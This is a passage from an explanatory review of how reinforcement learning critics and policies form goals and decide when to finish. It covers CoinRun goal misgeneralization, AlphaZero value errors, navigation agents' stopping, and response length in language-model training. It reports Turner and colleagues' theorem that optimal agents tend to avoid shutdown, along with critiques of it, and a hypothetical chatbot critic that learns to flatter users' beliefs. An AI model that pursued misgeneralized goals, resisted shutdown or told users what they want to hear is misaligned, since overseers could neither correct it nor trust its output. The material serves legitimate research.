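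The agents still handled enemies and obstacles well in the test levels, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in unfamiliar situations but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for.

Touching the coin is the finishing action here, and running past it is a continuing action. Touching it brings a reward of 10. Taking one step past it and coming back brings a discounted reward of 10 × 0.999², or about 9.98, so the correct finishing margin is only 0.02. More varied coin positions in training largely fixed the failure while the discount factor stayed the same, so the narrow margin doesn't explain it.

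Langosco and colleagues plot how often their agents ran past the coin but don't state the rates in the text. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that its agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent that a baseline agent achieved. The coin often lies on the route to the end, so an agent can collect it by accident. *CoinRun* suggests that the extra 3.63 percentage points could simply come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The agent missed the coin in 40.87 per cent of levels, so it ran past the coin in at most that share.

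Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would collect it. Their agents missed the coin less often than such a policy would, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level during training. So the coin may have influenced the agents somewhat, though clearly not enough to make them seek it out.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents did much better in the test levels, and more random placement helped further. An agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 10 units of reward in each of those levels, or 0.2 per level averaged over the whole training set. This loss was evidently enough for training to correct the behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 per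 cent of each training level, and its agent coped with coins anywhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agents later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training helped, but agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

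### Collecting keys instead of opening the last chest

Another of their games is the closest match to an agent that puts off finishing. The agent moves through a maze, collects keys and uses each key to open one chest, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests.

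The agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the collected keys displayed in a corner of the screen, and left the remaining chests closed. If collecting the surplus keys takes 100 steps, discounting reduces the value of the last chest by about 10 per cent, whereas never opening the chest loses its entire value.

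The reward function contained no bonus for collecting keys, although the agent's behavior looks like the result of one. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it happened more often than opening chests and was correlated with reward in training. A designer would fix a shaping loop by removing repeatable bonuses from the reward, but that could not fix this agent because its reward had none.

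They also propose a way to distinguish an agent with a wrong goal from one that is lost. They check whether a recorded path is better predicted by assuming that the agent is heading for some goal or that it follows a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. They tested this on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. The method gave paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered mostly at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

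### What the critic valued and what the policy did

Langosco and colleagues examined the critic separately. They showed it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view, and recorded its value estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also traced which pixels most influenced the estimates, and the end wall's influence appeared at least as strong as the coin's.

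They then changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. If the policy had followed the critic, the agent would have stayed just before the wall or come back after passing through. Apparently, the critic had learned to value the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

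PPO uses its critic only in training, to judge whether actions turned out better than expected, so the critic's mistaken values can't have directed the agent in the test levels. The critic's values could have shaped the policy during training, but they were roughly correct there, because a position beside the wall was also beside the coin. The policy probably learned to move right because that nearly always helped in training, where no position beyond the wall existed.

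An agent that chose actions by the estimates of a critic like this would stand at the wall, where the critic would predict a reward of nearly 10 with no coin in sight. If the agent kept learning there, the estimate would fall slowly, like any inflated estimate in a loop, but this error has a different origin. The estimate was accurate in every training level, so more practice on the same levels would not have revealed it.

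*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reason to expect the actor and critic to learn different things. The value of a state depends on everything that may follow in the current level, but the best next action often doesn't. A critic should therefore encode more about the particular level than an actor needs. In the paper's worked example, features that predict value perfectly don't contain enough information to choose the best action. The best policy using only those features repeats one action that prevents an early ending.

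Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the choice of critic affects how well training carries over to new situations. *WCM* (2026) studied models that control robots from images and written instructions. With an existing training method, their performance in unfamiliar conditions rose and then fell. Replacing all the critic's estimates with zero gave better results in unfamiliar conditions at a similar level of performance in familiar ones. The paper reasonably infers that the decline may be linked to the critic, but a single ablation can't show what the critic had learned to value.

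*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared a conventional discriminative critic for training language models with a generative one, which produces text to arrive at its estimate. The generative critic's squared error was only modestly lower on familiar data, but its advantage grew as the data became less familiar. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, its error was less than half as large as the discriminative critic's. Critics therefore do not have to overgeneralize from familiar patterns, at least for this kind of task.

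In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) study critics much as Langosco and colleagues did, by changing small parts of an observation and recording how the value estimate responds. They argue that a critic builds an implicit model of its environment after enough training. Even if they are right, a critic could model a level in detail and still attach value to the wrong part of it. Moving the coin in CoinRun while leaving everything else unchanged tests for this.

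### AlphaZero: a winning move in a position rated as lost

The policy can also be right where the value estimate is wrong. Like Leela, AlphaZero uses one neural network both to assign probabilities to moves (the policy) and to estimate the game's result (the value). Training pushes the policy toward the moves that AlphaZero's search prefers, and the value toward the game's final result. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that this objective does not require the two outputs to agree.

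Researchers trained AlphaZero on Tic-Tac-Toe, which has few enough legal positions to check the value estimate for each one. It soon played optimally, yet many of its estimates were badly wrong, especially for positions it had rarely or never visited in training. In some positions, the policy chose a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. An agent that chose moves by these values alone might miss the win. The error doesn't show in AlphaZero's play because its search tries the winning move and reaches the actual end of the game.

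4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four have too many positions to check every one, so Grupen and colleagues had a trained program play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move its search ranked lowest. This led it into positions that normal training had rarely covered. The researchers collected late positions with a squared value error above 1, out of a possible 4. In a won or lost position, an error that large means the estimate favours the wrong player.

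They also tested a remedy. During training, the program sometimes picks its move from the value estimates instead of from the search, so errors in the values affect its play and the games it learns from. It also trains on rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions, choosing the copy whose estimate differs most from the original's. The table compares this version with standard AlphaZero on the positions that standard AlphaZero got wrong. Divergence measures how much the search's move probabilities differ from those the values imply.

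| | 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Positions found | 10,241 | 52,768 |
| Average value error, AlphaZero | 2.63 | 2.36 |
| Average value error, with the remedy | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| Divergence, AlphaZero | 1.41 | 0.975 |
| Divergence, with the remedy | 0.327 | 0.425 |

These positions are deliberately chosen bad cases, so the averages don't describe ordinary play. The divergence also overstates the disagreement between the values and the policy, because the formula that turns values into move probabilities limits how much more likely one move can be than another. With one winning move and eight losing ones, perfect values would give the winning move a probability of only 0.48, and a policy that always chose that move would show a divergence of 0.73. This may partly explain why a version of AlphaZero trained from random Tic-Tac-Toe positions had accurate values but a high divergence.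 Grupen and colleagues read that result as evidence that accurate values can still be inconsistent with the policy.

The value errors don't depend on this measure. They show that good play is weak evidence of accurate values, even in a game as simple as Tic-Tac-Toe.

### The critic as the carrier of a goal

Some agents plan by searching for actions their critic rates highly, so the critic's values determine what they pursue. Designers train the critic to predict reward, but any feature that correlates with reward during training can help it do so.

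*What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of an online introduction to the subject, describes an imaginary chatbot whose designers want it to be honest. One component proposes a reply, and another predicts how the user will respond. A critic uses the internal state of the predicting component to estimate how much reward a human judge will give.

- The critic tends to learn whatever is simple for a neural network and predicts reward well.
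- A false reply often earns a low reward, so the critic could learn to give low values to replies that contradict what the system itself believes.
- But judges make mistakes. They reward some false replies that they believe, and penalise some true ones that they don't.
- The system also represents what the user believes. Comparing the reply with those beliefs is about as simple as checking it for honesty, and it predicts reward better.
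- Further training therefore favours telling users what they already believe.

In this example, the critic accurately predicts the judges' decisions, including their mistakes, so the mismatch is between the designer's goal and the reward. More data from the same judges would only strengthen the result, but better judges would help the chatbot. In CoinRun, the reward stayed correct but the critic's estimates failed in new levels, so the critic needed training levels with coins in other places.

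The introduction also discusses a critic that learns a messy collection of patterns that happen to predict reward, rather than a single recognisable goal. This would be closer to CoinRun, since such patterns could stop predicting reward in unfamiliar situations. The argument is a thought experiment, with no results from a trained system. According to the introduction, current language models don't work this way, because they have no separate critic of this kind and start by learning from human writing, which is probably part of why they are mostly nice.

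The introduction contrasts the imaginary critic with the human brain. According to the theory it favours, people get something like a negative reward just from imagining that others would disapprove, even when they don't expect anyone to find out. The chatbot's reward depends only on what the judge notices. The introduction credits the researcher Steven Byrnes with recent progress in understanding how human preferences work, but says there is no good theory yet and no known way to give an AI system a similar reward.

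### How far more varied training helps

A sceptic could call these ordinary generalization failures, in which a network learned a shortcut that worked on its training data and more varied data removed the shortcut. The CoinRun results support this view well, since placing the coin randomly in one level out of 50 produced most of the improvement. Langosco and colleagues also classify goal misgeneralization as a failure to generalize, but they treat it separately because a capable agent with a wrong goal can do more harm than an incapable one.

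Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the range of such errors narrows as systems become more capable and train on broader data, much as it does in people. He doubts that a model trained on text from nearly all areas of human knowledge would hoard keys and ignore chests. When he proposed this strategy to GPT-4o, the response described it as inefficient and stated that the points came from the chests. He also notes that many known examples involve very simple systems.

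GPT-4o's answer shows that it understood the rules Thorstad described. It is weaker evidence about how an agent would act after reinforcement learning, because an agent can understand a goal without pursuing it. The AlphaZero results show a similar but smaller mismatch between two outputs of one network. Thorstad's point about simple systems is fair, though, because the CoinRun agent learned only from game images and one kind of reward, and had no other source of information about why coins might matter.

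The harder problem for the sceptic is knowing what to vary. The original CoinRun agent had already trained on 100,000 levels, but that variety didn't help because the coin was at the end of every level. Moving the coin is obvious to someone who already suspects that the agent is following the wall, but in a complicated task the designer may not know which feature the agent has learned to follow instead of the goal.

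Further learning in the new levels can reduce the dependence on a lucky guess. The replication of CoinRun also tested an agent that kept learning in the test levels without any reward information there, and the agent learned to pursue the coin. This method requires access to the new kind of level but no labels for it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimise its worst expected regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, instead of maximising its average return. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in one training level out of 10,000, and ignoring it there reduces the return by up to 10. The average return then falls by at most 0.001, which approximate training may never correct. Minimising the worst expected regret gives the rare levels full weight. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible under approximate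 training for the highest average return, but not under approximate training for the lowest worst-case regret.

In the paper's grid-world tests, standard training on randomly generated levels produced misgeneralization. Regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy the theory describes. These methods give extra weight to certain levels, so the right kind of variety can be less frequent, but the designer's level generator must still be able to produce it.

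The order of training also affects which goal an agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave −0.1. They then trained some agents in a second stage with a different object. They put each of 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

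The agents chose fairly consistently between pairs of unfamiliar objects, although their training had not covered how to make such choices. Scores fitted for each agent, one per object, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of pairs left out of the fitting. Agents also continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger and they learned less about the new feature. Correct examples that arrive late may therefore not displace a goal the agent learned early.

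The agents in these mazes generally followed shape more than colour. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line followed colour instead, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. So it is hard to generalise from one set-up to another about which features an agent will follow.

### Why most reward functions favour avoiding an ending

Another argument that agents tend to avoid endings does not depend on errors in the value function. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) concludes that, for most reward functions, an agent with perfect values does best to stay out of any particular terminal state, under the following assumptions.

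- The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- Rewards depend on the state, and the agent's policy is optimal for them.
- The agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1.
- A terminal state is one that the agent can never leave, and it keeps giving its own reward at every step.
- The agent can also reach at least two other states in which it could stay forever.
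- "Most" refers to the different ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the states.

Suppose an agent can reach one terminal state and three other states where it can stay indefinitely. Only the long-run average reward counts, so it should settle in the state with the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states, and in 18 of them the agent does best by avoiding the terminal state. With 99 other states instead of three, the terminal state is the best choice in only one assignment in 100.

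Turner and colleagues have related results for any discount factor, but these hold only when the agent's options after one action include a relabelled copy of all its options after the other. Their result for average reward requires less symmetry. They apply it to Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities.

The result doesn't carry over directly to tasks in which reward stops at the end, because the theorem allows a terminal state to keep giving reward. In the one-state example with γ = 0.99, any state that gives more than 0.01 per step ranks above finishing if the agent can stay there, and the designer has more chances to create such a state by accident when the environment has more states to stay in. At γ = 1, a single reward adds nothing to the long-run average, so finishing averages 0 per step. Continuing then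 ranks above finishing if the other rewards are positive and below it if they are negative, as in survival bias.

Although the reward in CoinRun favours ending the level, the agent fails to end it because it learned a different goal. This differs from Turner and colleagues' theorem, where the values are exact and the reward itself favours staying out of the terminal state.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

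Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments and that agents can't observe the full state in most real tasks, but they expect their main conclusions to hold anyway. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers learned policies in a separate chapter, which suggests that the step from optimal to learned policies needs its own argument. Turner and colleagues also accept that some reward assignments are more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward. Someone who wants a task finished will deliberately assign a high reward to finishing it.

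Thorstad presses this last point. An agent acts on the values it has, and the theorem describes what would happen if someone shuffled them. In his example, which has eight states, shutdown has a value of 3 and no other state has more than 2. This agent shuts down, although most rearrangements of the same values would make it do something else. To conclude that real agents will probably avoid shutdown, we have to assume that training could easily have produced the other arrangements. Turner and colleagues' model contains no training process, so it can't support that assumption.

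He also proposes a variation called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large group of connected states that the agent can never leave, each standing for something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and there are three places to stay outside it, it contains the highest reward in three quarters of all reward assignments. By the same reasoning, most agents should enter and stay. Either this is true and designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or it is false because a sensible agent would treat all the dream states as equivalent to being shut down, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

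The theorem does achieve its aim of describing optimal behaviour across all arrangements of a reward. Counting arrangements also seems more reasonable when chance determines part of the reward, as it does when a preference-learning algorithm has no information about the reward's overall level. It is least reasonable when a designer has deliberately chosen the reward at the ending.

Langosco and colleagues connect the two lines of argument by warning that a system competently pursuing a wrong goal may tend to seek power. Goal misgeneralization would supply the unintended goal, and the theorem would suggest that this goal probably favours avoiding shutdown. This argument requires learned goals to resemble random assignments of reward, but the experiments suggest that they don't. The wall, the keys and the favoured shapes all regularly occurred alongside reward in training. Whether a learned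 goal favours an ending therefore depends on what accompanied endings in training. In CoinRun, every successful level ended beside the wall, but the policy learned to move right, and ending a level does not complete that goal.

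## Agents that must decide when they are done

In CoinRun, touching the coin ends the level automatically. Many other agents have to declare that they have finished. A robot following directions must stop at its destination, a language model must end its answer, and a software agent must submit its work. Such an agent can complete its task and keep going, or end the episode before the task is complete.

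### Reaching the goal without stopping there

In vision-and-language navigation, an agent follows written directions using camera images. On R2R-CE, a common indoor benchmark, it can move forward 25 cm, turn 15 degrees or stop, and it succeeds only if it stops within 3 metres of the goal. Researchers also report oracle success, which counts every episode in which the agent came that close, even if it did not stop there.

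*AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 published results on buildings that the agents had not seen in training. Oracle success exceeds success by 5 to 13 percentage points. The best system has a success rate of 73.2 per cent and an oracle success rate of 78.2 per cent. The paper's own, much smaller system has a success rate of 53.3 per cent and an oracle success rate of 62.2 per cent, averaged over three training runs.

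Wrong stopping explains all of this gap, because in these episodes the agent came close enough to the goal but didn't stop there. The gap leaves out episodes in which the agent stopped too early, before reaching the goal. AlphaNav stopped without having made any decision within 3 metres of the goal in 34.0 per cent of episodes, and it came that close but still failed in only 8.9 per cent.

Karim and colleagues measured the effect of both errors by replacing parts of one trained agent with perfect information. The table gives the resulting success rates as percentages.

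| | Learned stop | Perfect stop |
|---|---|---|
| Learned route | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| Perfect route | 84.6 | 99.7 |

A perfect stop raises success by 18.9 points, but the gap between this agent's success and oracle success was only 8.6 points. At least 10.3 points of the gain must therefore come from episodes in which the agent stopped before getting near the goal. Stopping too early caused more failures than continuing past the goal, and choosing the wrong route caused more than either.

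AlphaNav stops when a classifier gives a probability above 0.9 that the goal is near. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 reduces success from 53.3 to 48.5 per cent, and even choosing the best threshold for each building in hindsight raises it only to 54.2. The agent often misjudges where it is, and changing the threshold can't correct those mistakes. The classifier learns from labels that mark positions within 2 metres of the goal. It doesn't estimate future reward, so its errors are not direct evidence about value functions.

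Navigation agents that use large language models sometimes leave the goal after reaching it and sometimes stop too early. *Uni-LaViRA* (2026) classifies the failures in 1,800 trials across six benchmarks. In 9.6 per cent of trials, or about a quarter of the failures, the agent came within 3 metres of the goal and then walked away. It also stopped early at wrong targets, in one case about 11 metres from the goal. In five of the 18 failures in *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), the agent followed an essentially correct route but stopped at the wrong landmark, each time with at least 380 moves left.

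Reaching the goal area more often doesn't necessarily produce more successes. The full system in *C²Nav* (2026) reached the goal area in 41 of 100 episodes and succeeded in 31. Without a component that judges progress between places, it reached the goal area in 43 episodes but succeeded in 26.

Some benchmarks also count an agent as successful if its time runs out while it is at the goal. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 episodes and reports a success rate of 52 per cent. In 18 episodes, the surrounding software accepted the model's decision to stop and the position was correct. In the other eight successes, the agent happened to be near the goal when it used up its allowed actions. One episode ended 0.68 metres from the goal while the model was still issuing commands to move forward. The model failed to finish in these episodes, but they don't show whether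 it assigned a higher value to continuing.

### A drone that flies past its destination

*X-Fly* (2026) gives a clearer example of an agent that reaches its goal and keeps going. A drone follows written directions through a simulated city and should stop within 20 metres of its destination. To save computing time, it carries out eight movements before looking again. The researchers recorded each flight with stopping switched off, then used the drone's stop probabilities to work out where it would have stopped. The table shows the outcomes in familiar cities as percentages.

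| Training and control | Success | Never reached the goal | Stopped early | Stopped late | Reached the goal but never stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one movement at a time | 46.6 | 28.0 | 19.1 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Imitation, eight movements at a time | 16.5 | 30.8 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 47.8 |
| With corrections on the drone's own flights | 63.5 | 7.1 | 21.2 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| With further training on outcomes | 74.2 | 6.6 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

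With eight movements at a time, the imitation-trained drone reached its destination about as often as before but usually flew on and ended elsewhere. Fewer chances to stop explain part of this. When the researchers took the flights made one movement at a time and allowed a stop only after every eighth movement, success fell from 46.6 to 32.1 per cent. The rest comes from the drone having to decide in unfamiliar positions. Its examples of stopping came only from the ends of expert flights, and it arrived at the goal from other positions.

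On the drone's own flights, the corrections labelled the first decision point inside the goal area as a place to stop. After that, the drone no longer failed to stop, but stopping too early became the most common failure. The final stage of training compared several attempts at the same task and roughly halved the early stops, while late stops increased slightly.

The reward in that final stage avoids the loops of repeated reward that shaping can create. The drone gets 20 for stopping in the right area, a bonus of 2 the first time it enters, and at most 2.5 for progress. A failed flight therefore collects at most 4.5 and incurs a penalty of 4.51, so its total is always negative. None of these stages used a learned value function. An agent can go past its goal because it has never seen an example of stopping there, even if no value estimate ranks continuing higher.

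### Ending an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each possible next token is an action. The finishing action is the end-of-sequence token, which ends the response. When trained on problems with checkable answers, the model usually receives a single reward at the end, and designers usually set γ to 1.

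The critic then estimates the final reward from each position in the response. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this is the probability of ending with a correct answer. *TPPO* (2026) points out that this is hard to learn because the whole response is either right or wrong, so every position in it gets the same target. If a model finds the right answer and then changes it to a wrong one, the target is 0 even for the position where stopping would have earned 1. The critic can learn the difference only from other responses that pass through similar positions.

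Even a perfect critic gives the model little reason to stop. Once the model has written a correct answer, it earns a reward of 1 whether it ends now or checks first, the same kind of tie as in the chess and maze examples. The tie lasts until continuing risks changing the answer or running out of space.

PPO doesn't directly compare the value of ending with the value of continuing. It samples a response and raises or lowers the probability of each token according to its advantage, an estimate of how much better that token turned out than the critic expected. With γ = 1, the surprise at position t is

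δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

and the advantage adds up this surprise and the later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later prediction errors count. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus V(sₜ). At lower values, the advantage depends more on the critic's predictions at intermediate steps. This method, called generalized advantage estimation, often uses λ = 0.95.

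### How delay can soften a negative reward

Suppose every answer the model can produce is wrong and earns −0.5. With discounting, a longer response has a higher return because it postpones the penalty. In the one-state formula, with R = −0.5, γ = 0.99 and no penalty for waiting, the finishing margin is (1−γ)R = −0.005. Waiting forever is therefore best, and a correct value function would rank continuing above finishing.

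Without discounting, the return is −0.5 at every length, but λ can still make length matter. Suppose the critic predicts 0 everywhere. The only prediction error is then at the end-of-sequence token, which gets an advantage of −0.5. With λ = 0.95, the token ten places earlier gets −0.30, and the one 100 places earlier gets only −0.003. These advantages add up to about −10 in any long response. PPO often averages over the tokens, so the average moves toward 0 as the response grows.

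| Tokens in the response | Return from the start, γ = 0.999 | Average advantage, γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 | Average advantage, γ = 1 and λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.453 | −0.099 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | −0.184 | −0.010 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | −0.00002 | −0.001 | −0.5 |

With λ = 0.95, training discourages the tokens of a short wrong answer more strongly than those of a long one. With a positive reward, it encourages the tokens of a short correct answer more strongly. The second column shows a real benefit of delay under the stated objective, but the third shows an artefact of estimation. The artefact would disappear if the critic learned to predict −0.5 everywhere, because its predictions would then match the reward.

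### Testing the effect of the reward's sign

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this mechanism explains why reasoning models often produce longer responses during training. They prove that the average PPO loss, which training tries to reduce, is proportional to

−R/(T(1−λ)),

plus an error term, where T is the number of tokens and R is the surprise at the last one. When R is negative, the loss falls as the response gets longer.

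The error term limits what this proves. If the critic's prediction changes by up to ε per token, the bound on the error is proportional to ε/(1−λ). The main term is certain to exceed the error only if ε is smaller than the size of the surprise R divided by the response length T. For a surprise of −0.5 and a response of 10,000 tokens, the prediction would have to change by less than 0.00005 per token. Real errors may partly cancel, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

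To test the idea, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it consistently failed, so the reward was always −0.5. As training went on, responses grew longer and the loss fell. They take this as direct evidence that reducing the loss makes responses longer. But the formula predicts a lower loss whenever responses get longer, whatever the reason, so the correlation alone can't show which caused the other.

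The explanation depends on the critic's predictions, but the plot from this run shows only loss and response length. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the predictions stay too close to zero because a penalty discourages large changes from their previous values. Such a penalty should only slow the critic's learning. If the reward is the same every time, the critic should eventually predict −0.5, and the pressure towards longer responses should fade.

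They also trained on problems the model could sometimes solve, expecting its responses to shorten. After training on eight problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response across four test sets fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens. Average accuracy rose from 57.0 to 58.4 per cent, entirely because of a gain on science questions; it fell slightly on all three mathematics sets. These results support the predicted direction of change, but they concern only the model's behaviour.

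### A faulty critic that made responses shorter

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) measured a critic in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Following common practice, they started the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score complete responses. The responses soon became much shorter, and accuracy fell.

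The problem arose because a reward model learns to score a response at its last token, so it tends to give unfinished responses low scores. A critic should instead predict how well the response will turn out. Yuan and colleagues plotted the critic's values by position and found that they were too low early in the response and rose later. Each new token therefore seemed to improve the response, which gave positive advantages to the tokens before the end, especially the earliest ones.

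The model favoured shorter responses even though rising values made continuing always appear to help. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the larger advantages of early tokens. Their plots don't compare ending with continuing at the same position, so the link between these advantages and shorter responses remains uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to infer behaviour from a value curve alone.

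The evidence that the critic caused the collapse is stronger, because the collapse no longer occurred when the critic was first trained on responses from the unchanged model, using λ = 1. The table gives the percentage of competition problems solved in a single attempt. GRPO, included for comparison, uses no critic.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 29.4 |
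| PPO with a pretrained critic and separate λ values | 41.9 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |

With λ = 0.95, less than 1 per cent of the final reward directly reaches the learning target 100 tokens before the end. The best version therefore used λ = 1 to train the critic and λ = 0.99 to compute the advantages for the model. Using 1 for both lowered the score to 29.4 per cent.

Researchers disagree about whether the model's advantages should use a λ below 1. Fatemi and colleagues recommend a lower λ because noise grows with response length at λ = 1. *Le Critique* (2026) recommends setting both values to 1, so that an inaccurate critic makes training noisier but doesn't bias it. A critic that overvalues continuing then doesn't systematically train the model to continue. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) describes a compromise that raises λ for longer responses. As responses get longer, the share of the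 final result that reaches the first token levels off at e^(−1/α), where the designer chooses α. For α = 0.5, that share is about 14 per cent.

A critic can also favour ending too soon when it supplies the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) freezes a trained critic and uses its score at the last token as the reward for further training. The score falls as responses get longer, partly because long responses are more often wrong. But some of the decline remains among equally correct responses, and a model trained on the raw score stops reasoning. The paper corrects for length separately among correct and incorrect responses, which preserves the difference between the two groups.

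### Responses that never reach an end

A model that keeps writing eventually hits a length limit, and the reward for a cut-off response can decide whether finishing is worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a cut-off response 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, finishing is worth

p − 0.5(1−p) = 1.5p − 0.5.

This is negative when p is below one third, so on hard problems the model does best by writing until it reaches the limit. Even a perfect critic would therefore value continuing above answering. Fatemi and colleagues avoid this incentive by giving −1 to any response without an answer in the required format, which makes a wrong answer better than none.

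Whether the limit counts as a termination or a truncation also matters here, as does whether to train on cut-off responses at all. *VETTA* (2026) trains the critic on the end-of-sequence token and on the tokens of responses that reach the limit without one. Those responses provide examples of failing to finish, but they help only if the target for the cut-off is suitable.

*Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a second value function that predicts how much text is still to come, while the usual one estimates how good the result will be. Leela similarly predicts how many moves are left in a game. Each token carries a length penalty, so the model gets an immediate signal about whether continuing is worthwhile, instead of a single penalty at the end. But Fatemi and colleagues warn that a penalty per token may train the model to stop before solving the problem.

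### Long responses without a critic

GRPO, the method in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, has no value function but can still produce overlong responses. It generates a group of responses to the same problem, then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of eight with one correct response, that response gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including the token that ends the response.

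Fatemi and colleagues prove that when the advantage is negative, lowering the probability of the end-of-sequence token reduces the loss. Training on wrong answers therefore makes the model less likely to end where it did. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two training stages to account for this effect. The first trains for accuracy with GRPO, and responses are expected to lengthen during this stage because most rewards are negative. The second trains for brevity.

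The effect disappears when all eight responses are wrong, because each reward then equals the average and every advantage is zero. When Fatemi and colleagues trained GRPO on four unsolvable problems, responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suspect the cause is another term in the loss, a penalty for departing from the original model, which may be smaller for short responses. So the same kind of failure made responses longer under PPO and shorter under GRPO, which has no value function. Response length alone isn't enough to tell what a value function ranks higher.

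### When an agent should submit its work

Agents that browse websites or write software take larger steps, such as clicking a button, running a test or submitting the result. *Digi-Q* (2025) distinguishes token-level value functions, which assign a value to each piece of text in a command, from turn-level ones, which assign a value to the whole command. With a turn-level function, an agent can compare "submit" directly with "run another test".

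*AgentPRM* (2025) defines the value of a step as the chance of success if the agent takes it and then continues as usual. *QLASS* (2025) adds an output to a language model to predict such values and uses them to help choose steps. Both treat submitting like any other step, so accurate values would be nearly equal for finishing now and finishing later.

How submitting and continuing rank depends on whether the values describe the best possible agent or the one that will do the work. Suppose an agent's program has an 80 per cent chance of passing. If another check carries no penalty and the agent can still submit the same program afterwards, continuing is worth at least 80 per cent under the best possible policy, so submitting can never rank strictly higher. But AgentPRM defines value by what the agent actually does. If the agent would break a working program one time in ten and never repair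 a faulty one, continuing is worth 72 per cent, 8 points less than submitting.

An agent may have accurate estimates of its actions' values and still not act on them. Luo and Pan (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found that a linear readout of language-model agents' internal activity could recover the relative values of possible actions, even when the agent preferred a worse one. They also built a controller that monitored this readout and adjusted the model's internal activity, which improved task results. The readout shows that the value information is present, but not necessarily that the model uses it. If the same holds for submitting, an agent could keep working after it is done even though its internal activity encodes a higher value for finishing.
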